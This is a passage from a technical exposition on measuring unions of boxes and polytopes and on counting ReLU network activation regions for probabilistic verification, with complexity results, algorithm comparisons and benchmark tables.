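In d dimensions, a corner is a point that no box extends beyond in every coordinate at once, and that loses this property if we lower any of its positive coordinates. When a new box extends beyond a stored corner in every coordinate, the method replaces that corner with up to d copies, each with one coordinate moved out to the end of the new box. For example, the rectangle [0, 3]×[0, 3] alone has corners (3, 0) and (0, 3). Adding [0, 4]×[0, 1] replaces (3, 0) with (4, 0) and (3, 1). In higher dimensions some copies are redundant, and the method identifies them by comparing a few stored coordinates.

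The number of corners can be of order n^⌊d/2⌋, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. Adding boxes in any order takes on the order of n^(⌊d/2⌋+1) steps, and sorting them along one axis first reduces this to n^(⌊(d−1)/2⌋+1). Chan's algorithm measures the same union in about n^(d/3) steps without listing any pieces. For 1,000 boxes, ignoring constants and logarithms, the worst cases are:

| Dimension d | Disjoint boxes | Steps for Chan's algorithm |
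|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁶ | 10⁴ |
| 6 | 10⁹ | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁰ |

Nobody had implemented Chan's algorithm, so Lacour and colleagues tested their method against the fastest available programs, on up to 1,000 boxes in 4 to 10 dimensions. With sorted input, their method was the fastest on all three kinds of random collection in five, six and seven dimensions. In four dimensions a specialised program was slightly faster. On collections designed to be hard, their method was the fastest in six, eight and ten dimensions, though the ten-dimensional collections had at most 150 boxes. The version that accepts boxes in any order did worse, and an unsorted version of a rival program was usually faster.

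### Cutting up the space outside

We can also find a union's volume by measuring the space around it. Dividing that space into convex pieces can take many more pieces than there are boxes, even if the boxes don't overlap. Michael Paterson and Frances Yao constructed n disjoint boxes in three dimensions for which any such division has at least on the order of n^(3/2) pieces. For 10,000 boxes that is about a million pieces, although we could find the union's volume by adding up the volumes of the 10,000 boxes.

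This lower bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, so the refutations of November 2026 don't affect it. It also matches Chan's running time for three dimensions. But it applies only to methods that list convex pieces, so it doesn't rule out a faster way to measure a union of boxes.

In *Decomposing the Complement of the Union of Cubes and Boxes*, Agarwal, Sharir and Steiger (2024) give an algorithm that divides the space outside n boxes into boxes. The number of pieces is on the order of n^(3/2) + κ, where κ is the number of corners on the union's surface. The algorithm slices space horizontally into about 8√n layers, each containing at most √n corners of the original boxes. A box that passes through a layer has the same cross-section throughout it, so a gap with such boxes on all four sides is a vertical shaft. If the shaft continues unchanged through several layers, the algorithm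 keeps it as one tall box instead of cutting it at every layer. Near boxes that end inside a layer, it builds vertical walls from their edges and cuts the resulting prisms into boxes.

The corner count κ can be anything from a constant to order n³. For example, 3,333 thin plates perpendicular to each of the three axes leave about 37 billion separate holes, and a list of pieces has to include every hole. Chan's algorithm would measure the union of these 9,999 plates in about a million steps, without visiting each hole.

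The space outside cubes is easier to divide. Agarwal and colleagues divide the space outside n cubes of any sizes into on the order of κ log⁴ n boxes, where κ is at most on the order of n². If the cubes are all the same size, κ is at most proportional to n, and on the order of n log n boxes are enough.

### When cutting is better than sampling

We usually have no reason to cut a union of boxes if we need its volume only once, because Chan's algorithm or a sweep is faster in low dimensions and sampling is faster in high ones. Cutting is more useful for general polytopes in two or three dimensions. Cutting a hundred triangles in the plane produces at most 45,151 disjoint pieces, whose areas we can compute exactly. The Karp–Luby–Madras algorithm makes about 17 million tests for a 1% error and 1.7 billion for 0.1%, while the work of cutting doesn't depend on the accuracy required.

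For a hundred polytopes in ten dimensions, each defined by 20 inequalities, Buck's formula gives a maximum of about 3 × 10²⁶ pieces. The true number may be far smaller, but sampling is still the safer choice because 183,000 tests are enough for a 10% error when volumes and samples are exact.

Stored pieces are most useful when we have many questions about the same union. Suppose we have the four disjoint rectangles we got by starting with C, and want to know how much area a new rectangle D = [1, 4]×[1, 3] would add. D has area 6 and overlaps the four pieces in areas of 2, 2, 1 and 0, so it adds 6 − 5 = 1. We don't need inclusion–exclusion because the pieces don't overlap. We could also estimate the answer from a stored random sample, but few of its points would help if the area being measured were small.

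This is why the Bayesian optimisation methods described earlier store disjoint boxes that fill the region not yet dominated. *Efficient Computation of Expected Hypervolume Improvement Using Box Decomposition Algorithms* (2019) finds these boxes by running a decomposition twice, using the corners from the first run as input points for the second.

With M objectives and N trials, the number of stored boxes can be of order N^⌊(M+1)/2⌋, or about a million for 100 trials and five objectives. *Approximation of Box Decomposition Algorithm for Fast Hypervolume-Based Multi-Objective Optimization* (Watanabe, 2025) describes how the software library BoTorch can limit this number by giving up some accuracy. BoTorch repeatedly cuts the space in half, keeps every box that lies wholly in the undominated region, and discards any unresolved box that fills no more than a fraction α of the whole. The default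 α is 1/1,000 for up to five objectives and 1/100 for more.

Watanabe states that fewer than 2/α boxes remain, which would be 2,000 for five objectives. The proof adds up the volumes of the boxes that were cut to produce the final ones, and assumes that none of these earlier boxes contains another. Because one can contain another, the argument only gives a limit of 2/α for each level of cutting. Watanabe also warns that a new trial may fall entirely in discarded boxes. Its computed gain is then zero, which gives the optimiser no indication of how to improve the trial.

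Disjoint pieces can also be used to compute quantities other than volume. *Computing the Integral R2 Indicator by Perspective Mapping and Box Decomposition* (2026) computes a different score for a set of solutions by integrating a weight function over each box and adding the results. Similarly, if some inputs to a network are more likely than others, we can integrate their probability density over each failing piece. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020) points out that if the reference point, the common corner of all the boxes, moves, we can keep the same decomposition and change only the coordinates that came from the old reference point.

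In high dimensions, we still have to estimate the volume of each piece after cutting, but the errors do less harm than in inclusion–exclusion because all the terms are positive. If every piece has a relative error of at most 1%, the total does too. The shapes of the pieces may cause more trouble, because repeated cuts can produce long, thin pieces, on which hit-and-run walks are slow.

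## The number of linear regions and the cost of summing them

Cutting overlapping polytopes into disjoint pieces can produce very many pieces. A ReLU network's activation regions are already disjoint, so we can measure the part of each region where the property fails and add up the volumes. The total time is the number of regions times the time to compute one volume, plus the time to find the regions.

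### A sum without corrections

Each input produces only one on/off pattern, so a sum over activation regions never counts a point twice.

Let R_a be the region with pattern a and f_a the network's affine formula there. If the property requires f(x) ≤ c on a polytope D, then

failing volume = sum over all patterns a of vol{x in D ∩ R_a : f_a(x) > c}.

Each term is the volume of a polytope. For the two-triangle network, the sum is 1/8 + 1/8.

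Using linear regions instead would give fewer pieces, but some may not be convex. In the network by Stargalla and colleagues from earlier, with three units in each of two layers, seven activation patterns occur. Two occur only on half-lines, which have no area, so five regions matter. The output is −x₂ on three of these, which together form one linear region, so there are three linear regions in total. The merged region isn't convex, so we would have to cut it in two to get polytopes, and merging would only reduce their number from five to four. Hanin and Rolnick prove that for almost all choices of weights, most activation regions lie in different linear regions, so merging usually saves little in larger networks too.

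### One hidden layer

In a network with a single hidden layer, each of the m units switches between active and inactive at one hyperplane. These hyperplanes divide the input space into cells, which are the activation regions. Buck's formula, which we used to bound the number of pieces in a set difference, gives the largest possible number of cells.

To derive it, let r(m, d) be the maximum for m hyperplanes in d dimensions, and add the hyperplanes one at a time. The last one is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, which the other m − 1 hyperplanes cut into at most r(m − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each piece splits one existing cell in two, so

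r(m, d) = r(m − 1, d) + r(m − 1, d − 1).

Starting from a single cell when there are no hyperplanes, Pascal's rule gives

r(m, d) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d).

Ten units with two inputs produce at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions. A hundred units with ten inputs produce at most about 1.9 × 10¹³, far fewer than the 1.3 × 10³⁰ conceivable patterns. But m units with at least m inputs can produce all 2^m patterns.

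Randomly chosen hyperplanes divide the whole input space into the maximum number of regions, but a bounded domain usually contains fewer. For the network with 20 hidden units mentioned earlier, the formula gives 211 regions in the plane, and Xu and colleagues found 91 of them in their square. Special weights can also lower the number. In the two-triangle network, both units switch along the same line, so there are two regions with positive area instead of four.

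### How depth can multiply regions

Within one region of the first layer, the sums that enter the second layer are affine, so the second layer's units cut the region along hyperplanes. Each unit follows a different hyperplane in the neighbouring region, so its boundary bends where it crosses a boundary of the first layer. Applying Buck's formula inside each region and multiplying over the layers gives an upper bound on the number of regions, which is of order n^(Ld) for L layers of n units each and a fixed number of inputs d.

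*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) tightens this bound by accounting for the units that are off. If j units of a layer with n units are off, the layer's output varies in at most n − j directions, and later layers can't increase that number. One example in the paper is a network with two inputs and three layers of two units each. The simple product gives a bound of 4³ = 64 regions, the paper's bound is 30, and the network has 20.

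A network with one input shows how the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. The function

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. If we feed its output into a second copy, each half of the interval produces a complete peak, so the graph has two peaks and four straight pieces. Ten copies in a row use 20 units and produce 1,024 pieces, whereas a single layer of 20 units can produce at most 21.

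*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that the maximum number of regions also grows exponentially with depth for more inputs, if the layers are wide enough. For example, a network with five inputs and 300 hidden units in a single layer has at most 2.0 × 10¹⁰ regions. With the same units in six layers of 50, the maximum is at least 2.4 × 10³¹ by the 2014 lower bound and at most 1.8 × 10³⁸ by the upper bound of Serra and colleagues.

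Serra and colleagues show that if a network has at least as many inputs as hidden units, putting all the hidden units in a single layer can produce more linear regions than dividing them equally among several layers.

### How many regions networks actually have

The networks with the most regions need carefully chosen weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) tested a network whose graph has exponentially many teeth. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and constants removed most of the teeth.

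They also proved that with random initial weights, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of units, whatever the depth. A unit adds many boundaries only if its sum crosses zero many times along the line. This requires either steep slopes or a constant that falls in the range where the sum oscillates, and random weights rarely produce either. In their experiments on recognising handwritten digits, the number of regions along an infinite line started very close to the number of units. It fell slightly early in training and then rose, but stayed within a small factor of its initial value.

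*Expressivity Saturation* (2026) gives a worst-case upper bound on the number of linear regions along a line, found by adding one to each layer's width and multiplying the results. For five layers of 32 units, the bound is 33⁵, or about 39 million, although the network has only 160 units.

Hanin and Rolnick proved in their paper on activation patterns that a network with d inputs and N units, with N at least d, has on average at most (TN)^d/d! regions per unit volume, where T depends on how steep the units' sums are and how concentrated their constants are. Their experiments suggest that the total over the whole space is about N^d/d!, which is also roughly the maximum for a single layer when N is much larger than d. For three layers of 32 units and two inputs, this gives 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. They trained such networks to memorise random labels for random points, a task where extra regions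 should help, and the number of regions still grew by only a small factor.

These results are less reassuring for networks with many inputs. The experiments on the digit networks, which had 784 inputs, counted only the regions that met a line or a plane, but a sum over regions has to include all of them. With 96 units and 784 inputs, the theorem's bound is 2⁹⁶ per unit volume, or about 8 × 10²⁸, which is no better than counting every possible pattern.

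Yarbrough and colleagues listed all the regions within a bounded domain for several benchmark networks. The table compares the number of regions in each network with N^d/d!. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, TaxiNet guides an aircraft along a taxiway, Stanford Bunny represents a three-dimensional shape, and the last two networks perform control tasks.

| Network | Inputs d | Hidden units N | N^d/d! | Regions found |
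|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 2 | 1,064 | 566,000 | 280,217 |
| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 48 | 18,432 | 31,168 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | 39,835 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 128 | 1.8 × 10¹² | 734 |
| Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 6,370,164 |

With two or three inputs, the formula is within a factor of about two of the actual count. The Stanford Bunny network has more regions than any single layer of 48 units could produce, so depth increased the number of regions there. With five or eight inputs, the formula is far too high, partly because it counts regions over the whole space. If regions are spread evenly, halving every side of the domain divides their number by 2^d, or 256 for eight inputs. The counts in the table therefore apply only to the domains tested, and a larger domain could contain many more regions.

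Training also affects the number of linear regions. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) aims to reduce this number because it affects how hard it is to optimise over a trained network.

### The complexity of counting regions

Stargalla and colleagues prove that computing the exact number of regions is #P-hard even for a network with one hidden layer, under all six definitions of a region that they found in the literature. They start from the problem of counting the acyclic orientations of a graph, which are the ways of giving every edge a direction without creating a directed loop.

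For a triangle with vertices 1, 2 and 3, the corresponding network is

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₃) + ReLU(x₁ − x₃).

Each unit determines which of two coordinates is larger, which gives one edge a direction. Three edges can be directed in eight ways, but two of these form a loop, such as x₁ > x₂ > x₃ > x₁, that no input can satisfy. The network therefore has six regions, one for each order of the three coordinates. The same construction works for any graph, with one region for each acyclic (loop-free) orientation, and counting these orientations is #P-complete.

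For networks with at least three hidden layers and n inputs, even approximating the number of linear regions to within a factor smaller than 2^n + 1 is NP-hard. The proof turns a Boolean formula into a network whose output is zero except near the cube corners that represent satisfying assignments. Each satisfying assignment adds 2^n linear regions, so the network has one linear region if the formula can't be satisfied and at least 2^n + 1 if it can.

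This argument doesn't extend to activation regions, because hidden units still switch on and off where the output is constantly zero. For one hidden layer, it is an open problem whether a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the number of regions to within even a polynomial factor.

Stargalla and colleagues also report that counting linear regions is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs for networks with two or more hidden layers. So if FPT ≠ W[1], the exponent in the running time must grow with the number of inputs, as it does for unions of boxes.

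Counting activation regions takes little memory. An algorithm can go through all 2^N patterns, use linear programming to check whether each one occurs, and keep only a running total. We can add up the regions' volumes the same way, without storing the regions.

A volume can be easy to compute even when the regions that make it up are hard to count. For example, the volumes of all the activation regions in a domain add up to the domain's volume, which we can know without counting the regions.

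### Splitting regions layer by layer

Practical methods avoid checking every pattern. One starts with the whole domain as a single region and adds the units one at a time, from the first layer to the last. For each region, it computes the new unit's sum at every vertex. The unit cuts the region in two only if the sum is positive at some vertices and negative at others. Hanin and Rolnick used this method for their counts.

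In the six-unit network of Stargalla and colleagues on the square [−1, 1]², the first unit switches at the line x₁ = 0 and cuts the square into two rectangles. The second switches at x₂ = 0 and cuts these into four squares. The third switches at the same line as the second, so it adds no regions.

In the upper right square, the sum entering the first unit of the next layer is x₂ − x₁. It is 0, −1, 0 and 1 at the corners, so the unit cuts this square along its diagonal. In the other three squares the sum never changes sign, and the last two units do not cut any region. The method finds the five regions with positive area after considering far fewer than the 64 conceivable patterns.

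*Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) organises a similar search as a tree. If the first few on-or-off choices contradict each other, the search can skip every pattern that begins with them.

### Walking from region to region

The other approach starts in one region and moves to its neighbours across facets, the flat sides of a polytope that have one dimension less than the polytope itself. In a network with one hidden layer, crossing a facet normally switches only one unit. Xu and colleagues find the facets by reversing each of the region's inequalities in turn and using linear programming to check whether any points satisfy the new list. Any such points form a neighbouring region, and if there are none, the inequality was redundant.

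The algorithm puts each new neighbour in a queue and records the patterns it has found, so it never processes a region twice. In the network with 20 units, one region has four facets, so only four of its 20 reversed inequalities lead to a neighbour.

In a deeper network, crossing a boundary of the first layer changes the formulas for all later layers. Xu and colleagues therefore go through the regions of the first layer, then treat each one as a separate domain for the second layer, and so on. In one of their examples, a first layer of ten units divides a square into 20 regions, and a second layer of five units raises the number to 41.

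Yarbrough and colleagues use the same structure to divide the work among many processor cores. Walks inside different first-layer regions never overlap, so the cores don't need a shared record of visited regions. For each new region, their program Hyperlyve finds the largest ball that fits inside, then computes all the facets and vertices together instead of testing every inequality separately.

On a 64-core processor, Hyperlyve listed the 39,835 regions of the ACAS Xu network in 8.0 seconds, while two other tools, RPM and Relucent, took 350 and 1,212 seconds. Hyperlyve took about 16 minutes to list the 6.4 million regions of the Rejoin network, which neither of the other tools finished within an hour. Yarbrough and colleagues describe Hyperlyve as over 150 times faster than competing tools, but that figure comes from comparing it with Relucent on ACAS Xu. On the LunarLander network, which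 has 734 regions, RPM was slightly faster than Hyperlyve.

A walk can also bound the total failing volume before it finishes. The failing volume found so far is a lower bound. If we also measure the volume within the visited regions that satisfies the property, subtracting it from the domain's volume gives an upper bound. Splitting layer by layer gives no such bounds until some regions have passed through every layer.

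Measuring every region would also reveal whether rounding errors had caused the program to miss any, because the volumes should add up to the volume of the domain. Hyperlyve, for instance, discards any region whose largest inscribed ball has a radius below a small tolerance. A very thin region can still have volume, and many of them together could matter if failures are rare.

### The cost of the sum

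We can skip the volume calculation for some regions. The network is affine on each region, so if a linear property holds at every vertex of a region, it holds throughout, and the region adds nothing to the failing volume. If the property fails at every vertex, we need the volume of the whole region. Otherwise we cut the region with one more half-space and measure the failing part.

We can measure a polytope exactly by dividing it into simplices, the higher-dimensional versions of triangles and tetrahedra. Computing the volume of each simplex from a determinant takes on the order of d³ steps. The number of simplices depends on the polytope's shape, but a cube gives a rough guide because it has 2d facets, and Yarbrough and colleagues note that the regions between hyperplanes in d dimensions have at most 2d facets on average. A standard method divides a cube into d! simplices, one for each order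 of the coordinates, so computing one volume takes about d!·d³ steps.

The table uses this estimate for the case where every region needs a volume. It assumes 64 cores that each perform a billion steps per second. The last row describes a hypothetical network with a single layer of 100 units and a domain that contains all 1.9 × 10¹³ possible regions. Its listing time assumes that Hyperlyve would take about 0.15 milliseconds per region, as it did on Rejoin.

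| Network | Inputs | Regions | Time to list them | Steps per volume | Time for all volumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 2 | 280,217 | 78 seconds | 16 | under 0.01 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 39,835 | 8 seconds | 15,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| Rejoin | 8 | 6,370,164 | 16 minutes | 2 × 10⁷ | 34 minutes |
| Hypothetical | 10 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 90 years | 4 × 10⁹ | 35,000 years |

With two or five inputs, almost all the time goes into finding the regions rather than computing volumes. With eight inputs, computing the volumes takes about twice as long as finding the regions if every region contains failures, and about 20 seconds if only 1% of them do.

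With more inputs, we can estimate each volume by random sampling instead of dividing the polytope into d! simplices. The individual estimates don't have to be accurate if their errors are independent and average to zero. For example, if 40,000 failing pieces have equal volumes and each estimate has a standard error of 10%, the standard error of the total is only 0.05%. Systematic errors, such as those from random walks that are too short, may not cancel because they can all push the total in the same direction.

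Faster volume estimates don't reduce the number of regions. A single layer of 1,000 units with 100 inputs can have about 7 × 10¹³⁹ regions, too many to list even if measuring each one took no time.

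## What disjoint activation regions do and do not solve

Suppose we already have a list of 10,000 failing polytopes, with an exact volume and a source of random points for each. If they are disjoint, we can just add the 10,000 volumes. If they overlap, the Karp–Luby–Madras algorithm can estimate the volume of their union to within 1% using about 1.7 billion membership tests. Both computations take polynomial time, so disjointness speeds up a step that was already feasible.

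On a disjoint list, the estimator turns into the same sum, because every sampled point has weight 1.

Partial disjointness helps almost as much as full disjointness. If a property can fail in three ways, a sampled point lies in at most three polytopes, all from the same activation region. Running the network on the point identifies that region, so three tests are enough to find the point's cover number. The relative variance is at most 1/3, and about 13,000 samples give an error of 1% with probability 3/4, regardless of the number of regions.

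These savings all require a complete list of regions, but a verifier starts with the network's weights, and the list can be exponentially longer than the network's description.

### Boolean formulas as networks

A small construction shows how hard the problem is without a list. Take the formula (v₁ or v₂) and (v₂ or v₃), which five of the eight assignments satisfy. Give each variable an input between 0 and 1, and read an input above 1/2 as "true". Let

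- s₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 1/2) + ReLU(x₂ − 1/2)
- s₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 1/2) + ReLU(x₃ − 1/2)

Each sum is positive exactly when its clause is true. The network outputs the smaller of the two sums, which a second layer can compute as f = s₁ − ReLU(s₁ − s₂). If the property requires f ≤ 0, the violating set fills five of the eight cubes with side 1/2, apart from some boundary points, so its volume is 5/8.

The same recipe works for any formula of this kind. A negated variable uses ReLU(1/2 − x_i), and further layers take the minimum over more clauses. With d variables, the violating volume is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^d, so computing it exactly is #P-hard. For inputs on a grid, Marzari and colleagues proved in 2023 that counting the violating inputs is #P-complete. They used an earlier proof that verification is NP-hard and showed that it matches each satisfying assignment with exactly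 one violating input.

Allowing relative error doesn't make the problem easier. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, the violating volume is zero, and an estimate with relative error ε must also be zero. If it has one, the volume is at least 2^(−d), and the estimate must be positive. An FPRAS that took the network as input would therefore decide satisfiability in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Every other problem in NP would then have such an algorithm too. The same argument applies to estimates within any factor, even a million.

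A ReLU network f is continuous, so if f(x) > c at one input in a box-shaped domain, then f exceeds c on a small ball around x, and the part of that ball inside the domain has positive volume. In every verification problem with strict violations, the violating set is therefore either empty or has positive volume, so estimating its volume with relative error is at least as hard as deciding whether a violation exists. This can fail when violations are not strict. If we require f < 1 in the two-triangle network, the property is violated only at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have no area.

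The volume covered by a list of boxes is easy to approximate, but the uncovered volume can be hard to approximate. For a network, both are hard, because changing which outputs count as failures swaps them.

### One input is enough

The formula's variables don't need separate inputs. The tent function t from the last section rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second. From a single input x, a deep network can compute x, t(x) and t(t(x)), and use these three numbers in place of x₁, x₂ and x₃. As x goes from 0 to 1, they run through the patterns

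000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100,

where 1 means "above 1/2". Each pattern occupies an interval of length 1/8. The five patterns that satisfy the formula happen to be neighbours, so the violating set is the interval from 1/4 to 7/8, with length 5/8 as before.

With d variables there are 2^d intervals, but the network needs only polynomially many units. Given a list of the intervals, Klee's method would quickly find their total length. The problem is #P-hard even though the intervals are disjoint and measuring one takes a single subtraction, so neither overlap nor measuring single intervals makes it hard.

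Verifying a network with many inputs can be hard even when it has only one hidden layer. Such a network can encode a formula whose clauses each have three literals, where a literal is x_i or 1 − x_i. Its output is the sum of one term per variable and one term per clause. The variable term is x_i − ReLU(2x_i − 1), which is the distance from x_i to the nearer of 0 and 1. The clause term is ReLU(1 − the sum of the literals). At a satisfying assignment, the total is zero. Conversely, if the total is below 1/8, every input is within 1/8 of 0 or 1, and rounding the inputs gives a satisfying assignment, because a clause with three false literals would contribute more than 5/8. A property requiring the total to be at least 1/8 therefore fails somewhere exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

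If the number of inputs and the number of layers are fixed, the number of activation regions is at most polynomial in the number of units. Each region's failing part is a polytope in a fixed dimension, so we can compute the exact total volume in polynomial time.

### Additive error and one-sided bounds

None of this affects additive error, which we can still keep small by testing random inputs. Additive estimation is easy because zero is an acceptable estimate when the volume is smaller than the allowed error. For example, if a formula with 300 variables has one satisfying assignment, the violating volume is only about 5 × 10^(−91).

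Zero is also a valid lower bound, and CountingProVe, a randomised method by Marzari and colleagues, takes advantage of this. It samples some violating inputs, cuts the domain at their median along one coordinate, keeps one of the two parts at random, and repeats until the remaining part is small enough for an exact count. It then multiplies that count by 2^s, where s is the number of cuts. Each part had a 1/2 chance of being kept, so the result is correct on average. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds twice the true count with probability at most 1/2. Halving the result of each run and taking the smallest of ten runs therefore gives a bound that is too high with probability below one in a thousand. The bound may be much too low, and the exact count at the end of each run can still take exponential time.

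In theory, estimating the count isn't much harder than finding one violation. Results from the 1980s, beginning with work by Larry Stockmeyer, show that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can approximate such counts to any relative error if it can call a solver for NP-complete problems. Exact counting appears to need much more than such a solver.

### Rival classes in one region

Activation regions separate inputs by the states of the hidden units, but within one region, the sets of inputs where a property fails in different ways can still overlap. Suppose one region is the unit square, where a classifier gives class 0 a score of 1/2, class 1 a score of x₁ and class 2 a score of x₂. The property requires class 0 to have the highest score, so it fails where x₁ > 1/2 and also where x₂ > 1/2. Each of these sets has area 1/2, but their union has area 3/4 because both other classes score higher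 than class 0 on a quarter of the square.

We can remove the overlap by counting each point only for the class that wins there. Class 1 wins where x₁ > 1/2 and x₁ > x₂, which has area 3/8. Class 2 wins on the mirror image, so the total area is 3/8 + 3/8 = 3/4.

With ten classes, class 0 has nine rivals. In each activation region, inclusion–exclusion would need up to 511 terms, while splitting by the winner needs at most nine polytopes, the same number as the overlapping ones. We could also count each input under the first rival that beats class 0. This gives areas of 1/2 and 1/4 in the example and needs fewer inequalities than splitting by the winner, but it doesn't show which wrong answer the network gives.

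The safe part of each region is a single polytope, because class 0 is predicted where its score exceeds every other class's score. In the example, the safe part is a square of area 1/4, so the unsafe part has area 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. Subtraction is a poor choice when volumes are approximate and failures are rare.

The split produces so few pieces because each way to fail is a single inequality. If each way to fail combined several inequalities, the problem would become general set difference, and the number of pieces could multiply.

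### Overlapping domains and overlapping outputs

Overlap can also come from the inputs we choose to check. Suppose the rectangles A, B and C are three domains for one property, and the network fails only on the square [3, 4]×[1, 2]. Checking each domain separately gives a failing area of 1 out of 8, or 12.5%. Adding the three failing areas gives 3, but the total failing area is 1, or 5.9% of the union. The same thing happens when we check robustness on boxes around data points and some of the boxes overlap.

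To correct for this without cutting up the domains, we can draw points from them as Karp and Luby do and give each failing point a weight of 1/m, where m is the number of domains that contain it. A sampled point lands in the failing square with probability 3/24 and then has weight 1/3, so the estimate averages 24 × 3/24 × 1/3 = 1.

Disjoint activation regions in the input space can have images that overlap completely in the output space. In the two-triangle network, both regions map onto the interval [0, 1], so the lengths of their images add up to 2, but the union has length 1.

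A theorem in *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) helps to explain why. It describes the network's graph, the set of all input–output pairs, as a projection of a union of polyhedra in a larger space with extra coordinates for the hidden units. There is one polyhedron per on/off pattern, and two of them can meet only where some unit's sum is exactly zero. A projection that keeps the input coordinates preserves this separation. If we project onto the outputs alone, the pieces can overlap, and measuring the set of reachable outputs becomes an ordinary union problem.

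### Blurred boundaries between regions

Fast verifiers replace undecided ReLU units with linear bounds, which can make neighbouring regions overlap. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1, a first unit h = ReLU(x), and a second-layer unit with sum z = h − 1/4. The second unit switches at x = 1/4. Before a verifier has split on the first unit, it might bound h only by x ≤ h ≤ (x + 1)/2, so x − 1/4 ≤ z ≤ x/2 + 1/4. Under these bounds, the second unit may be on wherever x ≥ −1/2 and may be off wherever x < 1/4. The two branches overlap between −1/2 and 1/4, which is 3/8 of the domain.

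*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) adds up probabilities over such branches. For the upper bound, it counts every input that may belong to a branch and may satisfy the property, so an input in the strip can count twice. For the lower bound, it counts only inputs that certainly meet both conditions, so the strip counts in neither branch. Both bounds are valid, but the strip leaves a gap between them.

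They call the strip's probability the "uncertainty level" and use it to decide which unit to split next. One version of their method always splits in the earliest layer that has an undecided unit. The sums in that layer are exact affine functions, so the strip is empty. In the example, splitting first at x = 0 makes z equal to −1/4 on the left and x − 1/4 on the right, so the second unit also has an exact boundary.

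When PREMAP, the tool by Zhang and colleagues, splits on a deep unit, it has to place a flat cut somewhere in the strip. Zhang and colleagues correctly note that any linear function between the two bounds gives disjoint pieces, but those pieces can still contain the wrong inputs. For example, if a verifier uses 0 as the lower bound for h, the lower bound for z is −1/4 everywhere, and a cut based on that bound puts the whole domain in the "off" branch. If the output is 1/10 − ReLU(z) and must not be negative, the branch would look entirely safe, although the output at x = 1 is −0.65. To avoid this error, a method has to leave out the strip or split the earlier units first.

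### Verifiers that split the domain

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) cites #P-hardness as the reason recent methods look for approximate or probabilistic descriptions of the relevant inputs. Most of these methods keep their pieces disjoint by repeated splitting.

PREMAP starts with the whole domain and finds affine lower bounds on the quantities that the property requires to be non-negative. The inputs where all these bounds are non-negative form a polytope on which the property is guaranteed to hold. If the polytope is too small, PREMAP splits the domain and repeats the process on each part, starting with the one where the missing volume, estimated from random samples, is largest.

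On the parking network with four lots, an exact method took an average of 53 minutes per lot and produced 13 polytopes. PREMAP covered 94.5% of the same volume with four polytopes in 1.1 seconds. On the VCAS aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the exact method took 106 minutes and produced 131 polytopes on average, while PREMAP covered 90.8% of the volume with 15 polytopes in 11 seconds.

Images are harder. When every pixel of a handwritten digit could change by up to 0.08, PREMAP covered 75% of the correctly classified inputs with 290 polytopes in under four minutes. It covered only 21%, with 954 polytopes, when an 8 × 7 patch in a corner could change arbitrarily. Zhang and colleagues estimate coverage by running the network on random points. This sampling already gives the failing fraction to within an additive error, and the polytopes add a description of where the network is safe.

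PV, the verifier by Boetius and colleagues, splits the domain into boxes and tries to prove that the property either holds everywhere or fails everywhere in each box. The boxes where it holds give a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the property, and the boxes where it fails give an upper bound. Both bounds are certain and converge to the true probability under mild conditions. On a robustness problem for ACAS Xu, PV took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, an earlier tool that splits the domain into disjoint polytopes.

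Boxes are easy to measure but fit slanted boundaries badly. If we divide the unit square of the two-triangle network into an N × N grid, with N even, the N cells along the slanted sides of the triangles remain undecided even with perfect bounds on f in each cell. We then know only that the failing area lies between 1/4 − 1/(2N) and 1/4 + 1/(2N). Narrowing this range to one percentage point requires N = 100, which still leaves 100 undecided cells, whereas splitting on the two hidden units gives the exact area with two regions. In d dimensions, halving the width of the range multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about 2^(d−1).

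Experiments by Wang and Tsiotras are consistent with this. They asked whether a network's answer stays the same under small random noise with probability at least 95%, and allowed two minutes per problem. On handwritten-digit networks with 784 inputs and six layers of 256 units, their method, which splits on units from the first layer onwards, solved every problem, while PV solved 23%. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, PV solved 92% and their method solved 48%.

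However, their program estimates the probability of each branch by random sampling, so its answers hold only with high confidence, usually above 99.99%. Running the network directly on about 46,000 noisy inputs would give the same confidence whenever the true probability is at least one percentage point away from 95%.

### Allowing the boxes to overlap

A verifier can also allow overlap to get a shorter list. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents RF-ProVe, which trains many small decision trees on 20,000 labelled random inputs. Each tree divides the domain into disjoint boxes. RF-ProVe collects each tree's boxes that seem to satisfy the property and removes any box that lies inside another. The remaining boxes may still partly overlap.

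It then tests 1,379 new random points in each box that contains too few samples. If less than 99.5% of a box satisfied the property, the chance that all these points satisfied it would be below 0.1%, since 0.995^1,379 is just under 0.001.

The table compares RF-ProVe with PREMAP and ε-ProVe, an earlier method that uses the disjoint boxes of a single tree. The last three tasks are control problems.

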